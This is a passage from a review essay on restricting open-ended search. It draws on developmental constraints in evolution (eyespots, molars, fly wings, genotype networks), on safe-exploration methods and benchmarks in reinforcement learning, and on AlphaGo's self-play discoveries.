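Designers can also restrict an open-ended search before any filter or ban applies, by giving it a generator that can make only some kinds of variant. Biological evolution works this way. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, but development, the process by which an animal grows from an egg, turns some genetic changes into new bodies far more readily than others. Natural selection can act only on bodies that development can produce. Evolution has still produced very different organisms, so it offers evidence about how much novelty a search can produce with a restricted generator.

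In 1985, John Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias toward producing some variants over others, or a limit on how much variants can differ, caused by the way an organism develops. Some constraints follow from physics and apply everywhere. For example, a limb is a lever, so changing its proportions to make it move faster also makes it push with less force. Others apply only to lineages that grow in a particular way.

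That definition covers both tendencies and absolute barriers. Biologists often call the tendencies developmental bias, which *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (Rohner and Berger, 2025) defines as a structure's propensity to vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose 99 of every 100 mutations affecting an animal's legs lengthen or shorten all four together, and one changes only the front pair. Selection could still lengthen the front legs alone by favouring the rare mutation. If every mutation changed all four together, selection could not do this, and the bias would be an absolute barrier.

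When a form is absent from nature, it is hard to tell whether constraints or selection explain its absence. This complicates the view that constraints mainly explain what never evolved, while selection explains what did. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* describes how David Raup used a simple mathematical model of growth to predict which mollusc shells are possible, then asked why some don't exist in nature. Perhaps no mutation produces them, or perhaps molluscs did grow them and selection eliminated them. Breeding experiments can help separate these explanations, because the breeder controls selection and can see whether the variants appear.

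### Butterfly eyespots

The butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has eyespots along the edges of its wings, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold outer ring. Eyespots on the same butterfly tend to be alike in size and in their proportions of black and gold. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) used selective breeding to try to make the eyespots differ in each trait. They bred some lines to make two eyespots both larger or both smaller, and others to make one larger and the other smaller. In a separate experiment, they did the same with colour.

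Before the breeding began, the two resemblances looked similar. The correlation between the paired eyespots was 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour, and some butterflies had mismatched pairs of either kind. In each generation, the breeders kept the 35 to 40 most extreme females in each line. The table shows how much the eyespots changed, on average, per unit of selection over ten generations:

| Feature | Same change in both eyespots | Opposite changes |
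|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Colour | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Breeding for opposite sizes worked almost as well as breeding for matching sizes, and soon produced combinations that hadn't existed in the starting population. Breeding for opposite colours achieved about a sixth as much as breeding for matching colours, and produced no new combinations.

Allen and colleagues think the difference comes from how eyespots form. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a signal whose strength largely determines the eyespot's size. Mutations can alter one centre without affecting the others. The surrounding cells turn black or gold depending on how much of the signal reaches them, and the signal levels that trigger each colour seem to be the same across much of the wing. To check this, the researchers pierced pupal wings in places where no eyespot normally grows, which makes the tissue form one.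 The new eyespots differed in colour between the lines bred for black and the lines bred for gold, although nobody had selected for colour there.

The barrier may not be permanent. The experiment used the genetic variation in one laboratory population, and a rare mutation that separates the colours could exist elsewhere or arise later. Allen and colleagues also can't rule out other causes, such as past natural selection on the two features. However, in related species too, eyespots on the same wing differ clearly in size but not in colour composition.

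*Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* argues that development not only constrained the evolution of eyespot colour but also played a part in the evolution of eyespot size, because sizes could change only through changes in development. The structure of a generator helps to explain why a search succeeds as well as why it fails.

The variants a generator usually makes are therefore a poor guide to what it could make under selection. Size and colour looked about equally flexible until researchers selected for unusual combinations. The same could happen in a search for programs. If one setting controls the memory limit for every part of a program, no edits to that setting can give one part more memory and another less, but separate settings would allow it.

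### A disputed rule for molar teeth

Development might also channel evolution along a narrow path. Mammals' molars form one after another, from front to back. In *Evolution of murine dentitions along the path of least developmental resistance*, Kavanagh, Evans and Jernvall reported a rule for the molars' relative sizes in mice, and found that it also predicted the range of size patterns in related rodents with different diets.

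Halliday and Goswami (2013), in *Testing the inhibitory cascade model in Mesozoic and Cenozoic mammaliaforms*, describe the experiment behind the rule. When the researchers took developing molars out of the animal, the back ones grew late, but early separation from the front ones restored their growth. The proposed explanation is that each molar inhibits the next one, while the surrounding tissue stimulates it. If *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and *m*<sub>3</sub> are the areas of the three molars, the rule is

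$$\frac{m_3}{m_1}=2\,\frac{m_2}{m_1}-1$$

If the first molar has an area of 4 and the second 3, the third should have an area of 2. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third should be 4. In both cases, the second molar is the average of its neighbours and makes up a third of the total area. Areas of 3, 4 and 3 break this rule.

Halliday and Goswami tested 132 living and extinct genera of mammals. In 86 of them (65%), the molars got steadily larger or smaller along the row, as the rule predicts. In the rest, the second molar was either the largest (39 genera) or the smallest (7). If the order of sizes were random, only a third of genera would fit, so there is a pattern to explain, but neighbouring teeth could resemble each other for other reasons, and related genera aren't independent tests. The second molar's average share of the total area was 34.58%, close to the predicted third, but any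 three teeth of roughly equal size would give a similar result.

Other tests have supported the rule less well. *Variation in Molar Size and Proportions in the Hominid Lineage* reports that about half the hominid species analysed fall outside the predicted region. In *Combined certainty and uncertainty across development frees phenotypic variation in evolution*, Zhang (2023) proposes a more general model and argues that the original model described only average forms.

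According to a University of Tennessee news release, Benjamin Auerbach and Charles Roseman concluded that the rule predicts well because of the arithmetic. Researchers normally divide the areas of the second and third molars by that of the first, which can create a relationship where none exists. Suppose the second and third molars always have an area of 3, and only the first varies. If the first has an area of 2, both ratios are 1.5, and if it has an area of 4, both are 0.75. The ratios rise and fall together although neither of the later teeth has changed. They also found that the model predicted the sizes of the arm's segments, even though the forearm forms after the upper arm and hand, which isn't the order the model assumes.

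This criticism doesn't explain why so many genera have a middle-sized second molar, because dividing by the first molar's size doesn't change which tooth is largest. But it removes much of the reason to treat molars as a clear case of a simple developmental rule deciding what evolved.

### Fly wings and the direction of evolution

In fly wings, the variants that arise match the forms that evolved much more closely. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, used data from more than 50,000 wings. They located 12 points where veins meet and turned these into 21 measures of size and shape. For each direction in which wing shape can vary, they then compared how much new mutations changed the shape in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* with how much the shape differed among species of the same family.

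Species differed most in the directions in which mutation produced the most variation. On a logarithmic scale, mutation accounted for 92% of the variation in how much species diverged in each direction, or 67% when the researchers used flies with only one copy of each mutation.

A shortage of suitable mutations can't by itself explain the match, because wings evolved much more slowly than mutation allowed. At ten generations a year, flies go through ten million generations in a million years, yet just 187 generations of mutation produce as much variation as an average million years of wing evolution did. Breeders can also change wing shape substantially within tens of generations.

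The explanation could still hold if most of these mutations do harm elsewhere in the body and are therefore useless to evolution. Rohner and Berger looked for such harm in 71 genetic lines of another fly, *Sepsis punctum*. They found no link between wing shape and survival, lifespan, body size, speed of development or reproductive success, though they note that their test could have missed weak effects.

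They also extended the comparison to more than 900 species and 185 million years. As well as mutation, they used differences between an individual fly's left and right wings. Both wings have the same genes and grow in the same conditions, so the differences show the directions in which development varies by accident. These differences predicted divergence with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for mutation. But if a lack of variation were holding evolution back, it should have been faster in the more variable directions, and it wasn't.

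Rohner and Berger therefore favour a different explanation, in which selection shaped both the species and how they develop. If certain combinations of wing features worked well for millions of years, selection may have favoured ways of growing that tend to produce those combinations. They acknowledge that biologists dispute how readily selection can do this.

*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. In Cai's simulations, selection acts only on wing size, and shape changes because the same mutations affect both. Simulating twenty populations of 500 flies for 20,000 generations reproduced the match between mutation and divergence seen in real wings. Strong selection on size also slowed the divergence of shape about a hundredfold compared with no selection. Real wings have diverged more than 10,000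 times more slowly than they would without selection, so the simulations may account for only part of the slowness.

Data from real flies provide some support for the idea. Selection on a trait uses up its genetic variation. Relative to the variation that mutation supplies, wing size has kept only about a fifth as much as a typical shape measure.

These studies suggest that developmental bias matters for forms that evolved as well as for those that never did, since it predicts differences between species. They don't show that the bias caused those differences. Similarly, when a computer search's discoveries resemble the variants its generator makes most often, the generator may have prevented other discoveries, or the selection rule may have rejected other variants. Only changing the generator while keeping the selection rule the same would distinguish the two explanations.

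### How limits on variation could help

In their theory of facilitated variation, Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argue that some limits help evolution produce new forms. Cells divide, move and communicate by processes that have changed little for hundreds of millions of years. Evolution mostly changes when, where and how strongly these core processes act. Because the processes adjust to one another, a random change often produces a working body.

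A longer limb, for example, needs a longer bone and muscles, nerves and blood vessels to match. A mutation that lengthens the bone can be enough, because the other tissues largely adapt to the bone as they grow. If each of the four parts needed its own one-in-a-thousand mutation, all four would occur together only once in a trillion births. But the core processes that make this adaptation possible can hardly change, because so much depends on them. Similarly, if a search built programs from reliable components, more of its variants would run, but it could not find a program that needed a different kind of component.

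It is hard to measure how much conserved core processes helped, because nobody can repeat the history of life with processes that are less conserved. But the theory explains why a generator with fewer possible outputs might find more useful ones in a fixed number of trials.

Andreas Wagner has studied another way evolution can keep something fixed and still explore. Many genotypes (complete sets of genetic instructions) can produce the same form. If single mutations connect them, they make up a genotype network, and a population can drift through it without changing its form. Along the way, it comes within one mutation of forms it couldn't reach before.

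The genetic code contains a small example. Cells build proteins from amino acids, each specified by a word of three genetic letters. Six words specify the amino acid leucine. Changing one letter of CUU, one of the six, can lead to six other amino acids. Changing CUU to CUG and then to UUG keeps leucine in place but brings methionine, serine and tryptophan within one further change, and none of these was one change away from CUU. Together, the six leucine words are one letter change away from ten other amino acids.

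Not every set of equivalent genotypes forms a single network. Serine has six codons, but four begin with UC and two with AG, and no single-nucleotide change leads from one group to the other. As with the random bans on designs, the number of permitted variants matters less than whether the search can move between them.

Genotype networks suggest that a safety rule can fix one property of a program without stopping the search, as long as many different programs have that property and small edits connect them. If only one program had the property, the search could not change that program without breaking the rule.

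Evolution may also favour simple forms before selection acts at all. Iain Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that random genetic changes produce simple and symmetrical structures more often than complicated ones, because short sets of instructions are easier to hit by chance. They found this bias in RNA molecules, protein complexes and a model of gene regulation. Their argument puts an upper limit on the probability *P* that a random genotype produces a form *x*:

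$$P(x)\le 2^{-aK(x)-b}$$

Here *K*(*x*) estimates the length of the form's shortest description, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the system. If *a* is 1, a form that needs ten more bits of description has an upper limit 1,024 times lower. This bias helps a search when good solutions are simple and hinders it when they have to be complicated. It doesn't make the results safer, since many viruses have simple, highly symmetrical shells.

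### How far the comparison with open-ended search holds

The limits on biological variation did not arise to protect anyone. Development excludes bodies that can't grow, whether or not they would have been harmful, and evolution still produced venom, parasites and deadly bacteria. Biology therefore provides evidence that a process can stay inventive when the variants it can generate are restricted, but hardly any about what happens when someone removes the dangerous variants and tries to keep the useful ones.

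Living species are also a biased sample. Survival works as a minimal criterion, and lineages whose development kept them from adapting may have died out. Suppose 100 lineages had different developmental limits, and 95 died out because theirs were too rigid. A biologist who studied the remaining five might conclude that developmental limits do little harm. A safety limit that designers choose for other reasons has not been through this kind of selection, so it could easily be too rigid, like the limits of the 95 lineages that died out.

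Another difference is that evolution can sometimes change its own limits. If Rohner and Berger are right, selection gradually reshapes development to produce more useful variants. Safety limits normally have to stay out of the search's reach and change only when people revise them, because a search that could rewrite them might remove the protection. In *Hyperagents*, for example, the search could not change the scoring procedures.

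Selection may limit an artificial search more than a restricted generator does. *On the Critical Role of Divergent Selection in Evolvability* (2016) distinguishes possibilities that an encoding can't represent from those that it can represent but selection keeps the search from reaching. An encoding is the way a system represents its candidates, and it plays roughly the role that development plays in animals. The paper argues that selection is often the more important limit in evolved robots, because rewarding progress towards a fixed goal tends to eliminate lineages with greater long-term potential. Where this is true, a search might lose little from forbidding some variants compared with what it already loses from a poor selection rule. However, most of the supporting studies measured the potential of individual candidates, and the paper calls for more tests on whole populations.

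### Tame foxes and cane toads

People have also tried to steer living things deliberately, and two of the attempts that Ecoffet and colleagues cite had very different results. In 1959, Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in the Soviet Union. Lyudmila Trut, who later led the project, reported in 1999 that the breeders usually let no more than 5% of males and about 20% of females reproduce. The tamest class of foxes, those eager for human contact, made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations.

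The breeders tested each fox's behaviour and chose the parents, but they didn't restrict which variants arose. Features they hadn't selected for, such as floppy ears and white patches, also appeared. The speed of the change may be partly misleading, because the founding animals came from fur farms, where earlier breeding had probably already made foxes easier to handle. The experiment shows that people can redirect an animal's evolution when they can measure the trait they want and control every mating. It gives little guidance for traits nobody knows how to test.

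People had neither kind of control over cane toads. In 1935, officials brought about 100 toads to Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they multiplied, and their poison killed many of the native predators that tried to eat them. They also continued to evolve. Toads at the front of the invasion developed longer legs, and the front's advance sped up from about 10 kilometres a year in the mid-twentieth century to more than 50 by the early 2000s. Even a thorough inspection of the original toads could not have shown how fast their descendants would move.

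## Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and its measured price

Researchers can train the same simulated robot with and without a safety limit and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun evolution with different limits on how bodies develop. Reinforcement learning therefore offers the best measurements of how much restricting trial and error reduces performance. A limit can reduce an agent's reward in two ways. It can forbid the most rewarding behaviour, so that even a perfect learner would earn less. It can also make the best permitted behaviour harder to find, because the agent learns nothing from actions it never tries. Designers accept the first loss when they impose a limit, but a better learning method may avoid the second.

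### A budget for harm

Most researchers describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its world, chooses an action, and receives a reward *r* and a cost *c*. The cost measures harm, such as driving into a hazard. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent has to find the most rewarding policy whose expected cost stays within a limit *d*:

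$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le d$$

The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards and costs count for less.

The limit applies to the average harm across runs, so if *d* is 25 and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, a robot could cause no harm in nine runs, then 250 units in the tenth, and still comply. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a limit on the average suits wear and tear but not collisions with people.

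The Lagrangian method enforces the limit by charging the agent a price λ for each unit of cost. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and the method keeps adjusting the price:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big)$$

Here *C* is the average cost of the current policy, and η sets how fast the penalty per unit of cost changes. Suppose the limit is 25, the average cost is 40, the penalty is 0.5 and η is 0.02. The new penalty is 0.5 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.8. A shortcut through a hazard earns 10 extra units of reward and adds 15 units of cost. At the old penalty its net value was 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so training favored it. At the new penalty its net value is 10 − 12 = −2, so training pushes the robot to go around the hazard. If the average cost then falls to 20, the penalty drops to 0.7.

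Agents often break the cost limit while they learn, because the penalty rises only after they have caused too much harm. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tracked four methods on simulated robot tasks. In one task, where a humanoid robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, three of the four methods went over the cost limit during training, although all four were within it by the end. One method's average cost over training was more than twice the limit.

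When the limit on safety cost is zero, the penalty weight can only rise, because the cost can't fall below zero. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the starting weight. A low one can permit unsafe behaviour, while a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

### Shields that block actions

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. This requires looking ahead. Suppose a car is 9 metres from a wall, needs 8 metres to stop, and moves 1 metre per step. The shield can allow one more step at full speed, but then it has to make the car brake, because after a second step the car could not stop in time.

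In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study a perfect safety filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the agent to a state from which it could no longer guarantee avoiding failure. They prove that an agent trained with this filter never fails during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that the best policy under the filter earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The filter leaves every action of a safe policy unchanged, so the filtered agent can do everything a safe policy can. It replaces all other actions with safe ones, so the agent can't gain extra reward by acting unsafely.

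The theorem removes only one of the two losses. It compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, so it doesn't show how much more reward an unrestricted agent could earn. It concerns the long run and gives no guarantee about the speed of learning. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the agent starts in a safe state, and that the rewards and the way the world responds to actions never change.

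Exact filters are hard to compute for complicated systems. Oh and colleagues report that the standard calculation doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions, while their test robots had more than 40 dimensions of sensor readings. They therefore used a simulator to train neural networks to approximate a filter.

One study tested two approximate safety filters on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter simulated what would follow from each proposed action and checked that the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two methods tested without a filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much final reward as policies trained without one. The violation counts cover only training on the tasks, not any crashes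 in the simulator while the filters themselves were learning.

### Safe sets that grow from a known start

Designers who can't predict which actions are dangerous may still know one that is safe. In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from a known safe setting and gradually tests others. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the value of every untested setting, with a margin of error, by assuming that similar settings have similar values. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes how SafeOpt chooses its next test. From the settings already classed as safe, it selects those that might be the best or might show that further settings are safe, then tests the one with the widest margin of error.

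SafeOpt treats each test as separate from the next. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that this makes its problem simpler than that of an agent whose decisions change its state. Matteo Turchetta and colleagues extended the approach to such agents in 2016. Their agent must also avoid places that are safe but have no safe way back.

This method can miss a safe region that is cut off from the start. Suppose a robot has nine possible settings, and a setting is safe if its safety margin is zero or more:

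| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

At the start, the designers know only that setting 2 is safe and that the margin changes by at most 1 between neighbours. Testing setting 2 reveals a margin of 2, which proves that settings 1 to 4 are safe. Testing setting 3 reveals the same margin, which adds setting 5 to the safe settings. The margin at setting 5 is zero, so it doesn't prove that setting 6 is safe, and no further test of settings 1 to 5 can add another. The method correctly avoids setting 6, but it never tries settings 7, 8 and 9, which are safe and give a higher reward than any setting it has found.

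A search through a space of designs can cross a narrow band of unsafe ones by taking a longer step. The robot could likewise switch straight to setting 9, but it has no evidence that doing so is safe, because all its evidence comes from settings near its current one.

GoSafe, which Dominik Baumann and colleagues published in 2021, tries to reach such regions by using a known safe setting as a backup. The robot starts a trial with an unproven setting while a program monitors its state. If the robot approaches a state from which the safe setting might not recover, the program switches to the safe one. In the example, the robot could try setting 9 with setting 3 as its backup. If it finished the trial without a switch, it would have a second safe region to explore.

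The program may switch to the backup too late. It has to estimate which states are recoverable, and a wrong estimate could let the robot fall. A backup also works only for harms that build up over time. It can't undo the harm from a message the agent has sent or a chemical it has released.

### How much extra loss the theory predicts

The clearest theoretical results concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Researchers measure performance by regret, the total payoff the learner loses by not choosing the best option every time.

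In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. If the current version earns μ<sub>0</sub> per round on average and the company tolerates a loss of a fraction α, the expected earnings of the options it has chosen must satisfy

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every round } t$$

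where μ<sub>I<sub>s</sub></sub> is the average payoff of the option chosen in round *s*.

The algorithm uses the current version until it has built up enough surplus to cover a failed experiment. Suppose the current version earns 0.5 per round and the company tolerates a loss of 10% (α = 0.1), so it must average at least 0.45. Each round with the current version adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untested version might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the company needs nine rounds with the current version before its first experiment. If it tolerated a loss of only 1%, it would need 99.

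With *K* alternatives and *n* rounds, the algorithm's regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where *L* grows very slowly with *n*. The first term is the regret of an ordinary algorithm without the limit, and the second is the price of the limit. With four alternatives and the numbers above, the second term is 80 if we ignore *L* and constant factors. The first is 200 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million, so the price of caution becomes small compared with the ordinary cost of learning. Saving the whole budget before running any experiments would be far worse, since it could multiply the regret by about 1/(αμ<sub>0</sub>), or 20 in this example. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case.

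These results assume that each option's average payoff stays the same. When payoffs can change in any way, Wu and colleagues' bound on the extra regret grows with the square of 1/(αμ<sub>0</sub>), which is 400 in the example. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

The company's limit covers its total earnings, so good rounds can offset bad ones. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a stricter rule, under which each action must be safe with high probability. Each action is a point in space, and its loss and safety both depend linearly on the same unknown numbers. The learner begins with random actions from a small region known to be safe, then gradually widens the region.

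How much the safety rule adds to regret depends on how close the best safe action is to the safety limit. If there is a gap between them and the learner knows its size, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds *T*, as it does without the safety rule. If the best action lies exactly on the limit, Amani and colleagues' bound grows with *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Over a million rounds, these rates give about 1,000 and about 10,000, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. The rates differ because the learner accepts only actions that it can show to be safe despite its margin of error. That margin eventually becomes small enough to admit the best action if there is a gap, but otherwise the learner always has to stay slightly short of it. Amani and colleagues didn't establish whether another algorithm could do better when there is no gap.

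Khezeli and Bitar (2019) found regret of about the square root of *T* in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, where an action is safe if its expected reward is high enough. Under that rule, the best action is also the safest, so caution sacrifices less reward than it would if safety and reward conflicted.

Even under the larger bound, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, so these safety rules delay success without preventing it. But linear problems are unusually easy, because a test anywhere gives information about actions everywhere and the safe actions always form a single connected region. The robot with nine settings has neither advantage and never finds its best setting, however long it runs.

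### Rewards and costs in simulated robots

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots pursue goals among hazards. It gave researchers a shared way to compare methods, and others later extended it as Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues based some of their tasks on Safety-Gymnasium but made most of those harder.

The study compared seven safety methods with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignored costs. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, with ten runs per method, and a policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table covers the six tasks in which PPO exceeded that limit even at the easiest level. The "safe" columns show the highest average reward that any method earned while staying below the limit.

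| Task | Easiest, no limit | Easiest, safe | Hardest, no limit | Hardest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to goals | 36.6 | 34.3 | 25.7 | 56.0 |
| Push a block to a goal | 64.5 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 40.8 |
| Circle a point | 127.0 | 114.5 | 127.5 | 57.7 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 205.9 | 176.6 | 206.2 | 125.4 |
| Run under a speed limit | 5,376 | 2,443 | 2,583 | 903 |
| Walk with some feet raised | 16.8 | 16.6 | 15.6 | 0.1 |

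At the easiest level, five of the six tasks had a safe policy that earned at least 85% of the unrestricted reward. The exception was the task with a speed limit, which directly forbids much of what that task rewards. At the hardest level, the best safe agent earned more than the unrestricted one at travelling to goals. In the other five tasks, it lost between 18% of the unrestricted reward (pushing a block) and nearly all of it (walking).

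At the hardest level, the walking robot had to keep four of its six feet off the ground. Every agent that stayed within the limit barely moved. The scores don't show whether walking safely is impossible or the methods failed to find a way to do it.

The table overstates how well the safety methods perform, because it shows the best one for each task, chosen after the results were known. Only one method, a Lagrangian version of PPO, stayed within the limit on every task at the two harder levels. At the hardest level, it scored 7.0 for travelling to goals, 18.5 for reaching with the arm and 0 for walking. Designers who need to choose a reliable method in advance may therefore give up much more performance than the table shows.

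Poor tuning accounts for some of the reward that agents appear to lose to safety constraints. The Lagrangian method earned a reward of only 26.6 on the easiest version of the block task. Tomilin and colleagues then changed a setting unrelated to safety, which controls how far a policy can move in one update. In shorter tests with three runs, this raised the reward from 25.3 to 81.2 while the safety cost stayed just below 25. The new reward was higher than the unrestricted agent's in the main comparison, although the same change might have helped that agent too.

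Lowering the safety limit from 25 to 15 reduced the Lagrangian method's reward considerably more than raising the limit to 35 increased it. When robots had to learn from camera images, the methods earned less reward and had more trouble keeping within the limit.

Wagner and colleagues tested what happens when the limit is zero. They trained eleven methods, including their own, SB-TRPO, on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. These are the results for five of them when a simple robot had to travel to goals among many hazards:

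| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

In this table, each safer method earned less reward. CPO's negative score means that its robot did worse than one that stood still, yet it still broke the rule in one episode out of seven. Allowing a cost of 15 made the older methods less safe on the simpler tasks without earning them much more reward, and it brought only modest gains on the harder tasks.

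### Avoiding a place instead of learning to act there

Wagner and colleagues use a small example to explain why a cautious method can do so badly. A robot can enter a workshop or stay outside. Inside, one action earns a reward and the other causes harm. The best safe policy is to enter and always take the harmless action.

CPO tries to keep every update within the limit on harm. When it can't, it ignores reward and reduces harm as fast as possible. At first the robot sometimes takes the harmful action inside the workshop, so going in more often would increase the harm, and CPO never makes the robot enter more often than it did at the start. If the untrained robot goes in one time out of ten, its average reward can never exceed a tenth of what the best safe policy receives.

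SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the largest possible reduction in harm (75% in the main tests). The robot can therefore keep entering the workshop while it learns the right action there. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method eventually finds the best harmless policy in any problem with finitely many states and actions.

The workshop is a stepping stone that looks dangerous only because the robot isn't yet skilled enough to use it. A rule that minimises harm at every step would remove it, even though the final behaviour is completely safe. Learning without that rule requires the robot to make some harmful mistakes. Wagner and colleagues accept this because they assume training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting.

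### Cases where a limit helped

One of Oh and colleagues' tasks rewarded the car for driving quickly around a circle inside a square wall. With the filter that simulated the consequences of each action, the car learned substantially faster than without a filter and earned more reward in the end. They suggest this is probably because driving faster near the wall often leads to a crash, so the filter spared the car many useless trials. The outer walls in Lehman and Stanley's maze did much the same for the robots. In Oh and colleagues' other task, the shortest path to the goal often avoided the obstacles anyway, and the filter sped up learning less.

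On the travelling task in Tomilin and colleagues' results, the best safe agent earned 56.0 at the hardest level, while the unrestricted agent earned only 25.7. Staying safe can't be the main reason for the higher reward, because a different safety method earned 52.7 there with an average cost of 191, far above the limit. Something else about how these methods learn probably helped.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents on the hardest level without the limit for half the available time, then imposed it by continuing with a safety method. This helped in only one task, walking along a path with hazards, where agents trained under the limit from the start had become too cautious. In the arm task, all but one of the methods ended up over the limit, which suggests that unsafe habits can be hard to unlearn.

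### How far these methods suit open-ended search

Hughes and colleagues hope to use safe exploration in open-ended search, along with methods that penalise an agent's side effects. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search within a set distance of behaviours known to be safe, and rejecting unsafe behaviours with shields or statistical bounds like SafeOpt's. However, Sheth and colleagues write that most safety frameworks assume fixed objectives, and Hughes and colleagues note that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to modify.

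The lack of a fixed task may not matter much for shields. Oh and colleagues' safety guarantee holds for any sequence of policies, and one shield can serve any number of tasks as long as the world and the definition of failure stay the same. A search that keeps generating new goals for a robot in one building could therefore keep the same shield. The performance guarantee is harder to transfer because it assumes fixed rewards, whereas novelty search rewards a behaviour less once it is in the archive. A system like POET also changes the terrain, so a shield designed for flat ground might fail among stumps.

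Growing a safe set outward suits open-ended search less well, because it depends on similar candidates being similarly safe. That assumption is reasonable for the settings of a flying robot, but changing one folder name in a program can make a routine clean-up delete somebody's files. Novelty search also favours the candidates about which earlier tests provide the least information. Keeping it close to known safe behaviours would slow it down and could leave whole regions unexplored, like settings 7 to 9 in the example.

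A more serious problem is that all these methods need someone to define the harm in a form that a program can measure or predict. Designers can do this for collisions, speeding or deleted files, and an open-ended search could use the same tools as a robot to avoid such harms. They can't do it when the harm lies in what a discovery reveals, as with the pathogen, so a shield would let the discovery through and a Lagrangian method would not penalize it.

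The benchmarks also measure how much reward an agent loses on a known task, which may differ greatly from how many discoveries it misses. A robot that keeps 90% of its reward under a safety limit might still never try an odd movement that would have led to a new skill. Another might lose half its reward because it has to find unusual routes around hazards, but learn more varied behaviour as a result.

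## Surprising discoveries inside narrow formal domains

Harm during a search is much easier to rule out in board games and formal mathematics, because the search can only make moves that the rules allow. A program can check each result, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, whereas a robot that tries a million bad movements will probably break.

The rules of a game or a mathematical system limit exploration very strictly, because a search can't reach anything outside them. If a search this confined can still surprise experts, then limits don't always defeat the purpose of open-ended search.

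### Self-play in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround the most territory. The rules fit on one page but allow about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> positions. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play, in which versions of the program play each other and learn from the results.

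In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played so early. Some commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in 10,000, but the stone proved valuable and AlphaGo won the game. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

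Professionals then learned from the programs. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared, and players tried previously unseen moves more often. Because the study compares different periods, other changes in how professionals train may account for part of the improvement.

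Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding winning strategies that human experts didn't expect, and people could improve by studying its earlier play. But they call its ability narrow. The rules of Go make the search manageable. Hughes and colleagues think people find the results novel and learnable largely because people invented the game. Self-play of this kind can't produce science that combines ideas from separate fields.

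### Evolving programs to solve mathematical problems

Mathematics is less confined than Go. The rules of proof are fixed, but anyone can define new objects of any size.

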